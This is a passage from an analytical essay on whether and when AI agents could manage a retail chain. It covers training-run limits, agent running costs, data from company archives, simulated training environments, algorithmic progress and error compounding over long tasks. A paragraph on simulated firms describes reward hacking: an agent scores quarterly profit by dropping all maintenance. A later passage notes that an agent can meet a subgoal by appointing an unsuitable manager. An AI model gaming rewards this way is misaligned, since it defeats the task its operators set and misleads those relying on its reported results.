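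A few companies also can't outgrow everyone else indefinitely. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share can't rise much further, their growth will depend much more on total production.

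### Why a later run can overtake a longer one

Companies can also get more compute by training for longer, but only up to a point. A developer who waits a year before starting can buy better chips and use better algorithms, so a short run that starts late may overtake a long run that started early. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. Suppose technology improves at a continuous rate g, and a developer with a fixed budget starts a run at time S and has to finish by time T. The compute that the run performs is:

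**compute = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)**

H₀ is the compute the budget buys per year of running at time zero. A later start raises the middle term and lowers the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length is 1/g. At that length, waiting one more day gains as much compute from better technology as it loses from the shorter run.

If only chips improved, at the rate measured in 2022, g was 0.281 and the best length for a training run was about 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms cut this to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets cut it to 6.5 months. However, a developer can use new money to add chips during a run, which removes most of the reason to wait for a larger budget. In May 2026 the researchers added a case with all these features, and its best length is 10.2 months.

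Epoch AI has since updated the estimate, using annual improvement rates of 3x for algorithms and 1.35x for chip performance per dollar. The rate g is then ln(3) + ln(1.35), or about 1.4, which gives a limit of 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). The table applies these rates to runs that all end on the same day.

| Length of the run | Effective compute, as a share of the best |
|---|---|
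| 3 months | 67% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 3 years | 17% |

A developer therefore loses little by training for a year but more than half by training for two. In practice the best length is probably somewhat shorter than the formula gives, because unpredictable progress makes long commitments risky and hardware breaks down. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log of training OPT, an earlier language model, which could not run for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to repair. The formula also assumes that a run keeps its original algorithm throughout. A company that improves the algorithm midway, or continues training an older model, has less reason to stop.

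Developers seldom publish how long their training runs last. Epoch had usable estimates for 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 1.4x a year. On that trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The fitted trend puts run lengths at four to five months in mid-2025 and a little over seven months in late 2026, but no company has confirmed these figures. When run lengths stop growing, compute growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless developers added chips faster.

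The limit on the length of training runs matters for managerial work more because it restricts feedback than because it restricts compute. If customers take a quarter to respond to a price rise, a system learning from real shops could see the full effect of two or three successive rises in an 8.6-month run. It could learn how one new shop manager turned out, but not whether closing a shop was wise. A thousand shops in parallel would supply a thousand examples of each decision, but the system would still have only two or three chances to try a new pricing policy based on the results of the last one.

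Companies can carry experience from one run to the next by training a new model on records of how the old one performed in real firms. But only about four year-long rounds fit between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Faster technical progress leaves less time for feedback within a run because it shortens the best run length. That length would be about twelve months if algorithms improved 2x a year, and under six months if they improved 6x a year. A compute-based forecast that AI managers will arrive within a few years therefore has to assume that they learn mainly from something other than waiting for results, such as simulations, expert judgement or skills that transfer from shorter tasks.

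### What an always-on agent costs

A developer pays to train a model once, but an AI manager works all year and every step it takes costs money. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent rereads most of its instructions and history at every step, so providers store text that the model has recently processed and charge much less when it reads the same text again.

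Suppose the agent managing the twelve shops takes a step about every 86 seconds, day and night, and processes 100,000 tokens each time, or about 100 million tokens a day. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 90 to 94 percent of tokens were stored input, 3 to 7 percent new input and 2.5 to 4 percent output. The example below uses 92, 5 and 3 percent. The prices, in dollars per million tokens, come from *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) and cover one Anthropic model and two OpenAI models.

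| Model | New input | Stored input | Output | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $98 | $36,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $292 | $107,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $58 | $21,000 |

Output makes up 3 percent of the tokens but more than half of each bill. The calculation leaves out the small surcharge some providers add for storing text. Without stored text, Claude Opus 5.5 would have to read everything at the full input price, and the yearly cost would rise to about $164,000. GPT-6 Astra costs up to twice as much when a request contains a lot of text, as it would with a long memory. At those rates it would cost about $186,000 a year.

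The number of tokens is the weakest assumption, because no one has established how many competent management takes. The Claude agent costs $3,600 a year at 10 million tokens a day and $360,000 at a billion. Quartz (2026) reports a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agents doing coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat or questions about code. If a manager agent directed forty AI workers and each used as many tokens as the manager, the whole team would cost about $1.5 million a year on Claude Opus 5.5. Still, on these assumptions a single AI manager would cost no more than many human managers earn, so price alone does not rule out using one.

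### Whether the work is getting cheaper

The price of a token can fall while the price of a finished piece of work rises, because newer models often use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, looking at models that offered either a better score or a lower cost than any before them. For a fixed score, the cost of running the test fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate was 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software and is the closest of the three to office work. But the 90 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall in cost.

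Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by between 3x and 18x a year. The researchers explain that if each token becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score becomes ten times more expensive. The cost of an AI manager will fall quickly if an older model can do the job, but early AI managers could be expensive if only the newest model is good enough.

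The measured fall in prices is much slower for the market as a whole. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that token prices for models of equal ability fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. It used 21,024 list prices and a scale of ability built from benchmark scores. All of the fall came from new models offering more ability at similar prices, and the price index did not fall between January and July 2026. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated rate of decline.

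Zhu could not determine whether completing a task had become cheaper, and he withdrew an earlier result that addressed this. His counts of tokens per task came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all the earlier months. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the lowest price of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling 13x a year. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that figure, too few to test it.

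The disagreement affects how soon a business could afford such a system. Suppose the first system able to run the twelve shops costs $1 million a year, and the chain would pay $40,000. The chain would wait two years if the cost fell 5x a year, but more than six at Zhu's rate of 40 percent a year.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising bills do not make automation unaffordable. Leading models complete tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and this share has not grown as the tasks have become longer. On this view, a longer task costs more to run because it contains more work. Epoch AI makes the related point that harder tasks often need more steps however well a developer trains the model. However, half of the attempts at that time horizon fail. Trying again costs little when a test catches the failure, but if the failed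 attempt was a supplier contract, the chain may spend far more on the consequences than it saved on the work.

### What could slow growth by 2030

Pilz and colleagues think power is the most likely constraint. Their projected 9-gigawatt machine would need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could make a power shortage at one location less serious by spreading a training run across several sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction of a site for training a model in 2030 has to start by about 2028. Forecasters will therefore have some warning of a power shortage.

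Memory could limit both training and use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2025, advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory) and high-bandwidth memory held back production of AI chips more than processors did. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory now accounts for 63 percent of the cost of a chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. A shortage would especially affect always-on agents, which need a lot of memory. However, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on leading models at the same time. That is far more than the first AI managers would need, though they would compete with every other use for that memory. Providers are also getting more out of their machines, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year while computing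 capacity grew 2.6x.

It is harder to judge whether financing will be a constraint. Spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly have to borrow or draw on reserves. Epoch nevertheless concluded from a study of Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Later projects would need larger sums. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 9-gigawatt site would cost about $340 billion, around a third of what the largest cloud companies are on trend to spend in all of 2027. If investors withdrew, developers could probably cut training faster than they cut services that bring in revenue. More capable models would then arrive later, while companies kept adopting existing ones.

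If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, slower growth in training compute changes a forecast less than one might expect. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes about 2.6 years if training compute grows 5x a year, and 3.4 years if it grows 2.5x, in line with chip production. If training compute stopped growing, the same increase would take 6.3 years from better algorithms alone. The estimates for the two slower cases are probably too optimistic, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. The delay is also longer when the required increase is larger. For a millionfold increase, slowing from 5x to 2.5x adds nearly two years.

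If companies or governments deliberately stopped large training runs for a year while construction continued, the date when AI could do managerial work might slip by less than a year, because the first run afterwards could use all the chips installed in the meantime. Existing systems could also keep working in firms during the pause, producing another year of evidence about prices, suppliers and appointments. If a lack of such feedback is the main thing holding AI managers back, the delay would be even shorter. If the pause had no end date, the forecast would depend on when someone lifted it.

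## Data from which a system could learn to manage

A system that cannot wait years to see the results of its own decisions could learn from writing about management, from company records, by copying managers or having them grade its work, by practising in simulated firms, or from the outcomes of other people's decisions. These sources vary greatly in size, and the largest contain the least information about whether decisions worked.

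### Public text

Language models already learn from the public web, which includes textbooks, annual reports, business journalism and a lot of advice for managers. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised with figures for 2024) estimates how much text the web holds and when developers will have used it all. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, the paper estimates the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of web text is worth training on, but developers can use the same text several times. After both adjustments, the usable stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

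The largest training sets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4x a year. If that trend continues, developers will use up the stock when training runs reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The median estimate for this is 2028, and it will very probably happen by 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is efficient, because smaller models are cheaper to run. This would bring the date forward by a year, when runs reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs of late 2026 may already be that big, though their developers have not published how much text they used.

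This limit matters less for management than for general knowledge of language and the world, because another hundred trillion tokens of web pages would mostly add more of the same kinds of writing. Accounts of managers' decisions are easy to find on the public web, and listed companies publish their results every quarter. But the web rarely records together the options a manager considered, what the manager knew that day, the choice and its result. An executive's memoir may explain why she closed a division and report that profits recovered, but she decided afterwards how to tell the story, and nobody knows what the division would have earned if it had stayed open.

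### What companies record

Company archives connect them much better. On 17 November 2026 a bankruptcy judge in New York approved Google's $10 million purchase of internal records from Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the archive includes an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service. Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million* also lists 7.2 billion records of competitors' flights, 7.5 billion passenger transactions going back to 2008, and files on revenue, prices, marketing campaigns and projects.

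If an email averages 200 tokens and a chat message 20 (both guesses), the archive's messages total 30 billion tokens, and it would take about 13,000 such archives to equal the usable public web. Google presumably wanted the kind of material more than the amount. ConsumerAffairs' *Why is Google buying defunct Spirit Airlines’ internal data?* reports that a Google spokesperson said only that the data could help improve the company's "products and AI models".

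A model trained on Spirit Airlines' archive might be able to trace a fare change from the first message proposing it to the bookings that followed. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* reports that whoever removes the personal details must preserve the links between emails, IT tickets and code changes, so that AI agents can learn work that takes many steps. Google's agreement with the flight attendants' union excludes disciplinary and safety records, medical data, drug tests and identity documents. These protections are sensible, but they remove much of the evidence of how supervisors dealt with employees who were doing badly. Spirit failed with about $8.1 billion in debt, and its records alone can't show which of its habits caused the failure, because a healthier airline may have had the same ones.

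Other sellers are smaller. SimpleClosure, a company that winds up failed startups, arranged nearly 100 sales of their messages, documents and code in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. Companies still in business now get offers too. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* describes six-figure bids, some expiring within 48 hours. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI data of all kinds will reach $6.48 billion in 2027. The newsletter post *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* relays a report that the data company Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year buying and licensing company records.

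Successful firms have more reason to refuse these offers. Mondaq's *Selling Company Data For AI Training*, a legal guide, warns that a sale may endanger trade-secret protection for pricing methods and strategy documents. Companies also don't own everything they store. Their email contains other firms' confidential information, and one of Spirit's software suppliers claimed to own some of the airline's records. Providers of workplace software hold many companies' messages, but Slack, one of the largest, says it does not train large language models on customers' data. Its terms also prohibit makers of connected apps from training them on data they extract. Although a great deal of this material exists, no single developer can obtain most of it.

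### What an AI system can find in a company's records

Lee makes the strongest claims for these records. His company built the system, which his colleagues call "Kai-Fu's Boss AI", that found two teams building the same feature and repeating each other's mistakes. It draws on what he calls "dormant data", such as meeting transcripts, support tickets and shared documents, which companies have always produced but could not easily use. He says executives can now query this material directly and compare a summary with the work itself. Techsauce's *The first AI Native from Dr. Kai-Fu Lee* reports that the system covers what people say in meetings because they make the important decisions there.

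01.AI's *Company Overview* lists Boss AI among its applications, so this is an executive's testimony about a product his company sells. Lee doesn't say how many false alarms the system raised or how many problems it missed. The anecdote is believable, but anyone who had read both teams' documents could have found the answer. Choosing which team should continue would have been a different kind of problem. Lee describes the system reading records to answer his questions, but he doesn't describe it learning from how his decisions turned out.

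Some executives are trying to get more conversation into the records. Wade Foster, who runs the automation company Zapier, wants most messages in channels that anyone at the company can read, so that AI agents can read them too. According to Mint's *Why your boss wants to make sure AI can read your Slack*, 79 percent of his own messages recently went to such channels, as did 98 percent of his marketing chief's. Zapier also records many video meetings. These messages and recordings would capture some of the talk that Mintzberg thought managers never wrote down. But people who know that a machine reads everything may share their doubts about a colleague by private phone call instead, so the larger archive would contain less candid talk.

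Staff can also resist data collection. In April 2026 Meta told employees that it would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026). Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. The stated aim was to teach models how people use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, so the programme might have taught them little about management even if it had continued.

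However complete an archive is, it lacks the results of decisions nobody took, such as whether a rejected supplier would have delivered on time.

### Demonstrations and ratings

Developers also pay people for examples of good work. OpenAI and Handshake AI, which recruits people to produce training data, have asked contractors to upload files from past and current jobs along with the original request for each one, according to *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* (Outlook Business, relaying a report by Wired). OpenAI provided a tool for removing confidential details.

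A model can learn a lot about drawing up a staff schedule from a request paired with the finished file, because the file is nearly the whole task. For the appointment of a shop manager, the files might include an advertisement, interview notes and an offer letter, but they would not show how the new manager performed unless the contractor added that later. Contractors also probably choose work they are proud of, so the data would include few of the mistakes they learned from.

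Ratings are easier to produce in bulk. If an experienced manager takes 15 minutes to grade a plan and charges $100 an hour, $1 million buys 40,000 ratings. Like imitation, ratings shorten the effective horizon. But to check the raters' judgment, a developer would have to compare their old ratings with later results, which requires the outcome data that the ratings were supposed to replace.

### Simulated offices and simulated firms

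Much of the recent money has gone into training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the result. Epoch AI interviewed people in this business and found that environments for mathematics and coding came first, while office work is now a major area of growth. Typical office tasks are finding information in the sales software Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old startup that sells environments, reached a valuation of $750 million. Jacobs reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on environments.

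Most of these products simulate office software rather than a business. A copy of Salesforce lets a program check whether an agent has filed the right report, but it contains no customers who leave when prices rise. A simulated firm has such customers, and its builder has to decide how they behave. If the builder assumes that a 10 percent price rise drives away 5 percent of customers, the agent learns to manage customers who respond that way. The builder needs evidence from real shops to get the figure right.

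The people Epoch AI interviewed also worried about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the task was meant to test. In a simulated shop that rewards quarterly profit, an agent might learn to stop all maintenance because the builder forgot to include breakdowns. A programmer can often spot reward hacking by reading the code a model wrote, but it is harder to spot in a business plan because cutting maintenance is sometimes sensible.

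Practice also costs more as tasks get longer. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that the compute for a single training task costs $480 per run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 if developers reuse the task five times. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in persuading developers that expensive tasks are worth buying, but the same arithmetic is easy to apply to the twelve shops. A year of Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $36,000 at list price, so 64 attempts at one simulated year would cost $2.3 million. A faster simulation would not lower this cost, because the agent would still have to process every step. Developers pay less than list price for their own models. They could also cut the cost by letting the agent act once a week instead of every minute and a half, but it would then get no practice in handling the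 constant interruptions that fill a manager's day.

### Learning from real outcomes

Only real outcomes show whether a decision worked in the world, and chance can easily hide the answer. Suppose firms' yearly results vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and a better purchasing policy adds 3 points. These numbers are illustrative. To compare two policies, a researcher assigns each to n firms at random and waits a year. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 30 × √(2/n). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the improvement has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

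**firms per policy ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / improvement)²**

This comes to 16 × (30/3)² = 1,600 firms per policy, or 3,200 in total, each observed for a year. A code test takes seconds and usually gives the same result when rerun.

| Standard deviation of results | Improvement from the better policy | Firms needed per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 10 points | 144 |
| 30 points | 3 points | 1,600 |
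| 30 points | 1 point | 14,400 |
| 18 points | 3 points | 576 |

Better measurement reduces the number of firms needed, as the last row shows. If last year's results have a correlation of 0.8 with this year's, adjusting for them cuts the unexplained variation from 30 points to 18 and the number of firms needed by almost two thirds. But old records make the problem worse, because firms do not adopt policies at random. A chain may change suppliers because the old one was already failing, and the chain's poor results that year would then make the new supplier look bad. The nearly 100 archives that SimpleClosure sold would be far too few even if their owners had assigned policies at random, and nearly all of those firms failed.

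Counting firms understates the data available on decisions that a firm can repeat. The retail chain can raise the price of one product in six shops and leave it alone in the other six, while testing dozens of other products at the same time. It would collect hundreds of comparisons a year and see the result of each within a few months. There could therefore be plenty of outcome data on pricing and stock control long before there is enough on appointments or closures, which are much rarer.

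### Whether skill transfers from short tasks

The best argument against treating outcome data as the binding limit is that human managers learn from so little of it. They do not observe 1,600 firms for a year before running one. A regional manager who appoints five shop managers a year makes a hundred appointments in a twenty-year career, far too few to discover small improvements by trial and error. Either managers bring judgement they developed elsewhere, or they are worse at these decisions than they think. In both cases an AI system could match them without thousands of firm-years of data. The shortage of outcome data may do more to prevent AI from greatly surpassing human managers than from equalling them.

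That argument works only if AI systems can also carry skill over from elsewhere, and there is little direct evidence that they can. Surge AI trained a model on office-type tasks in 27 categories, then tested it on three outside benchmarks not used in training. Vaughan (2026), who writes about coding tools, reports that the gains extended to software engineering, although the training contained no coding tasks. This is real transfer, but the researchers could automatically check results on both the training tasks and the new ones. Surge AI also sells training environments, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Its training collection shares a name with one of the benchmarks, Toolathlon, so that test may resemble the training more closely than the other two.

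How well training transfers to tasks that are hard to check is mostly guesswork. In the forum discussion *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks*, one participant guesses that training on a neighbouring task takes 3 to 10 times as many examples as training on the task itself. The example is learning to judge which of two proofs is clearer by solving more olympiad problems. Even if learning management this way took a thousand times as many examples, training on short tasks could still be faster, because computers can check millions of them before customers have finished responding to one price rise. But management may differ too much from such tasks for any fixed multiple to apply. A system can't learn from coding practice that shoppers in one town drive to the next when prices go up. An AI manager would have to discover that on the job, so the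 skill it most needs beforehand is the ability to learn quickly from a few ambiguous results.

Longer chains of reasoning also take more training, even when a computer can check the answer. *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* reports that, on artificial logic puzzles, the compute needed for training grew as a power of the number of reasoning steps, with a higher exponent for more expressive kinds of logic. This is much slower growth than doubling with every added step, so it gives some support to hopes of building long plans out of short exercises. But the puzzles don't involve waiting or luck, which are the main difficulties in learning from a firm's results.

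Performance at work is a more relevant test of whether skill carries over easily from checkable tasks to office work, and the results so far suggest caution. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The tasks came from one research organisation and were not management, and the models could have fallen short for reasons other than a lack of outcome data. Still, if skill carried over easily, the leading models should have done well.

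A better experiment would separate the two explanations. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal*, suggested measuring how well reinforcement learning generalises as problems become more complex. For management, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same short tasks and give one of them extra training on decisions and their results from a thousand firms. Both copies and a group of experienced managers would then receive other firms' files up to a certain date and predict the results of the price changes, appointments and closures that followed. If the extra training made little difference and both copies matched the managers, missing outcome data would not be the main obstacle. If only the copy with the extra training matched them, the missing data would be the main obstacle. The price changes should come from trials in which a chain picked the shops at random, so that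 the files also show what happened where prices stayed the same. Since the results already exist, the developer would not have to wait a year to score the predictions.

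## Engineering advances that long-running management would need

Engineers can make a given ability cheaper to train, and they can build systems that stay coherent over thousands of steps. An AI system that runs twelve shops for a year would need both advances. Researchers have been measuring training costs for longer than coherence, but their estimates of how fast those costs fall still range from about 3x to 60x a year.

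### How fast algorithms improve

If algorithmic efficiency improves 4x in a year, a developer needs a quarter of the previous year's training compute to reach the same ability.

Many forecasts use a figure of about 3x a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper covers *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. It treats a better algorithm as if it had enlarged the model and its training data, and estimates how fast these "effective" sizes grow. It leaves out *post-training*, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning and has produced much of the recent progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of 3x from the price study by Gundlach and colleagues. The price study's figure is less comparable than it looks because it measures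 the cost of running models, not of training them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related ability C to training compute F:

**C = k × log(F) + b**

Here k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Ho and colleagues' central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give about 6x a year. Because k is inside the exponent, small errors in it can change the result a lot. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. One generation implies 4x a year and another 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest ability,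 the central estimate was 9x.

The highest figures measure *catch-up*, which is how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, took several fixed scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average. Followers have an advantage because they can train on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute.

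The individual lines vary widely, with one implying 2x a year and another 30,000x. In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. Commenters also noted that newer models may score well partly because their developers tune them for benchmarks, which would inflate the estimate.

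| Source | What the figure covers | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues | The models with the best algorithms | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Epoch AI | All training (one researcher's best guess) | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | |
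| MIRI | Catch-up over the following year (forecast) | 20x | 2x to 200x |

The estimates for leading models are more useful than those for catch-up in forecasting when the first capable AI manager will appear. With training compute still growing 5x a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 2.6 years if algorithms improve 3x a year, 2.0 years at 6x and 1.8 years at 10x. The disagreement over algorithmic progress therefore changes the forecast date by less than a year. Catch-up affects what happens afterwards, including how soon a second supplier can offer a retail chain something similar.

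Algorithmic progress may also slow if growth in compute does. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the measured progress would then come from using a few old inventions at a larger scale. Better training data probably explains much of the rest, and those gains may not transfer to management, where the data are poor. All these estimates are based on text prediction or benchmarks. A developer who can train a model to answer science questions with a thousandth of the compute may save far less compute when training one to decide whom to appoint.

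### How errors accumulate

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail at most long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple case in which every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest run the agent can manage:

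**number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)**

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 98% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 202 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets an agent work ten times as long before it makes an error. A rise in accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it could extend an agent's run from a day to more than a week. The agent in the earlier cost example takes a step every 86 seconds. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would have an even chance of working for about 17 hours without an error. To have an even chance of working for a year without one, it would need an error rate no higher than about one in 530,000 steps.

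Human managers don't meet that standard and don't need to, because they correct many of their mistakes. If the agent caught 99 percent of its errors before they did harm, the 17 hours would become 69 days. Steps also differ greatly in importance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. An average step accuracy of 99 percent would look respectable for that run but wouldn't show what went wrong.

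### What happens after a mistake

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of an error stays constant. They gave models a dictionary in which each common five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns.

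Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long record of correct answers almost perfectly, but still did worse when the record contained errors.

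*Thinking models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one answer with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures probably no longer reflect what the best systems can do.

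It is less clear how widely thinking before answering would prevent self-conditioning. The thinking models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Deleting the history also helped models that did not think first. An agent can ignore its history when it only has to keep a running total, but a manager deciding whether to renew a contract has to look back at why the chain chose that supplier. Some of those earlier judgements will be wrong, and they won't be marked. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent tasks, and they describe success at their own task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

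### Learning longer tasks

Long tasks are also harder to train on. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 10-step task in 11 percent of attempts but a 50-step task in only about one in 70,000. If the reward comes at the end, nearly every attempt at the longer task goes unrewarded, so the training algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce. *h1* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simplified model of such tasks, that starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them exponentially reduces the number of attempts needed. In that model, the gradual method does as well as rewarding every correct step.

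*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning but differed only in how many actions an agent had to take. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Agents struggled to find a sequence of actions that worked, and the algorithm struggled to identify which actions had contributed to success. Training became more stable when the researchers let agents use actions that combined several steps, or divided the goal into subgoals. These changes improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way could often handle longer versions of the tasks without further training.

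A higher-level action in the retail chain might be "order next week's stock for this shop", instead of making forty separate entries in the ordering system. This would suit routine work, because the software carries out the order the same way every time. Subgoals are harder to transfer. "Appoint a shop manager by June" is easy to check, but an agent can meet it by appointing anyone, even someone unsuitable.

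Other evidence on transfer is less encouraging. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to complete 4-step tasks perfectly, but then solved only 25 percent of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. On the 8-step tasks, its accuracy after the fourth step was 68.8 percent when all its previous steps were correct. Four steps at that accuracy would succeed 22 percent of the time, so the step formula accounts for most of the failure. Training directly on the longer tasks worked better. The model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might transfer more, but the experiment shows that perfect performance on a short task does not guarantee even moderate performance on one twice as long.

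Training on longer runs can also teach agents bad habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares coding agents trained on runs of different lengths. Agents trained on longer runs recovered better from setbacks but did worse on some tasks that were already within reach. On one task, an agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while an agent with twice the training horizon succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many rounds. On another, the agent trained on longer runs often wrote a working program, spotted a small formatting fault and broke the program while fixing it. A manager agent with the same habit might disrupt staff by repeatedly revising a schedule that already worked.

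### Memory beyond one context window

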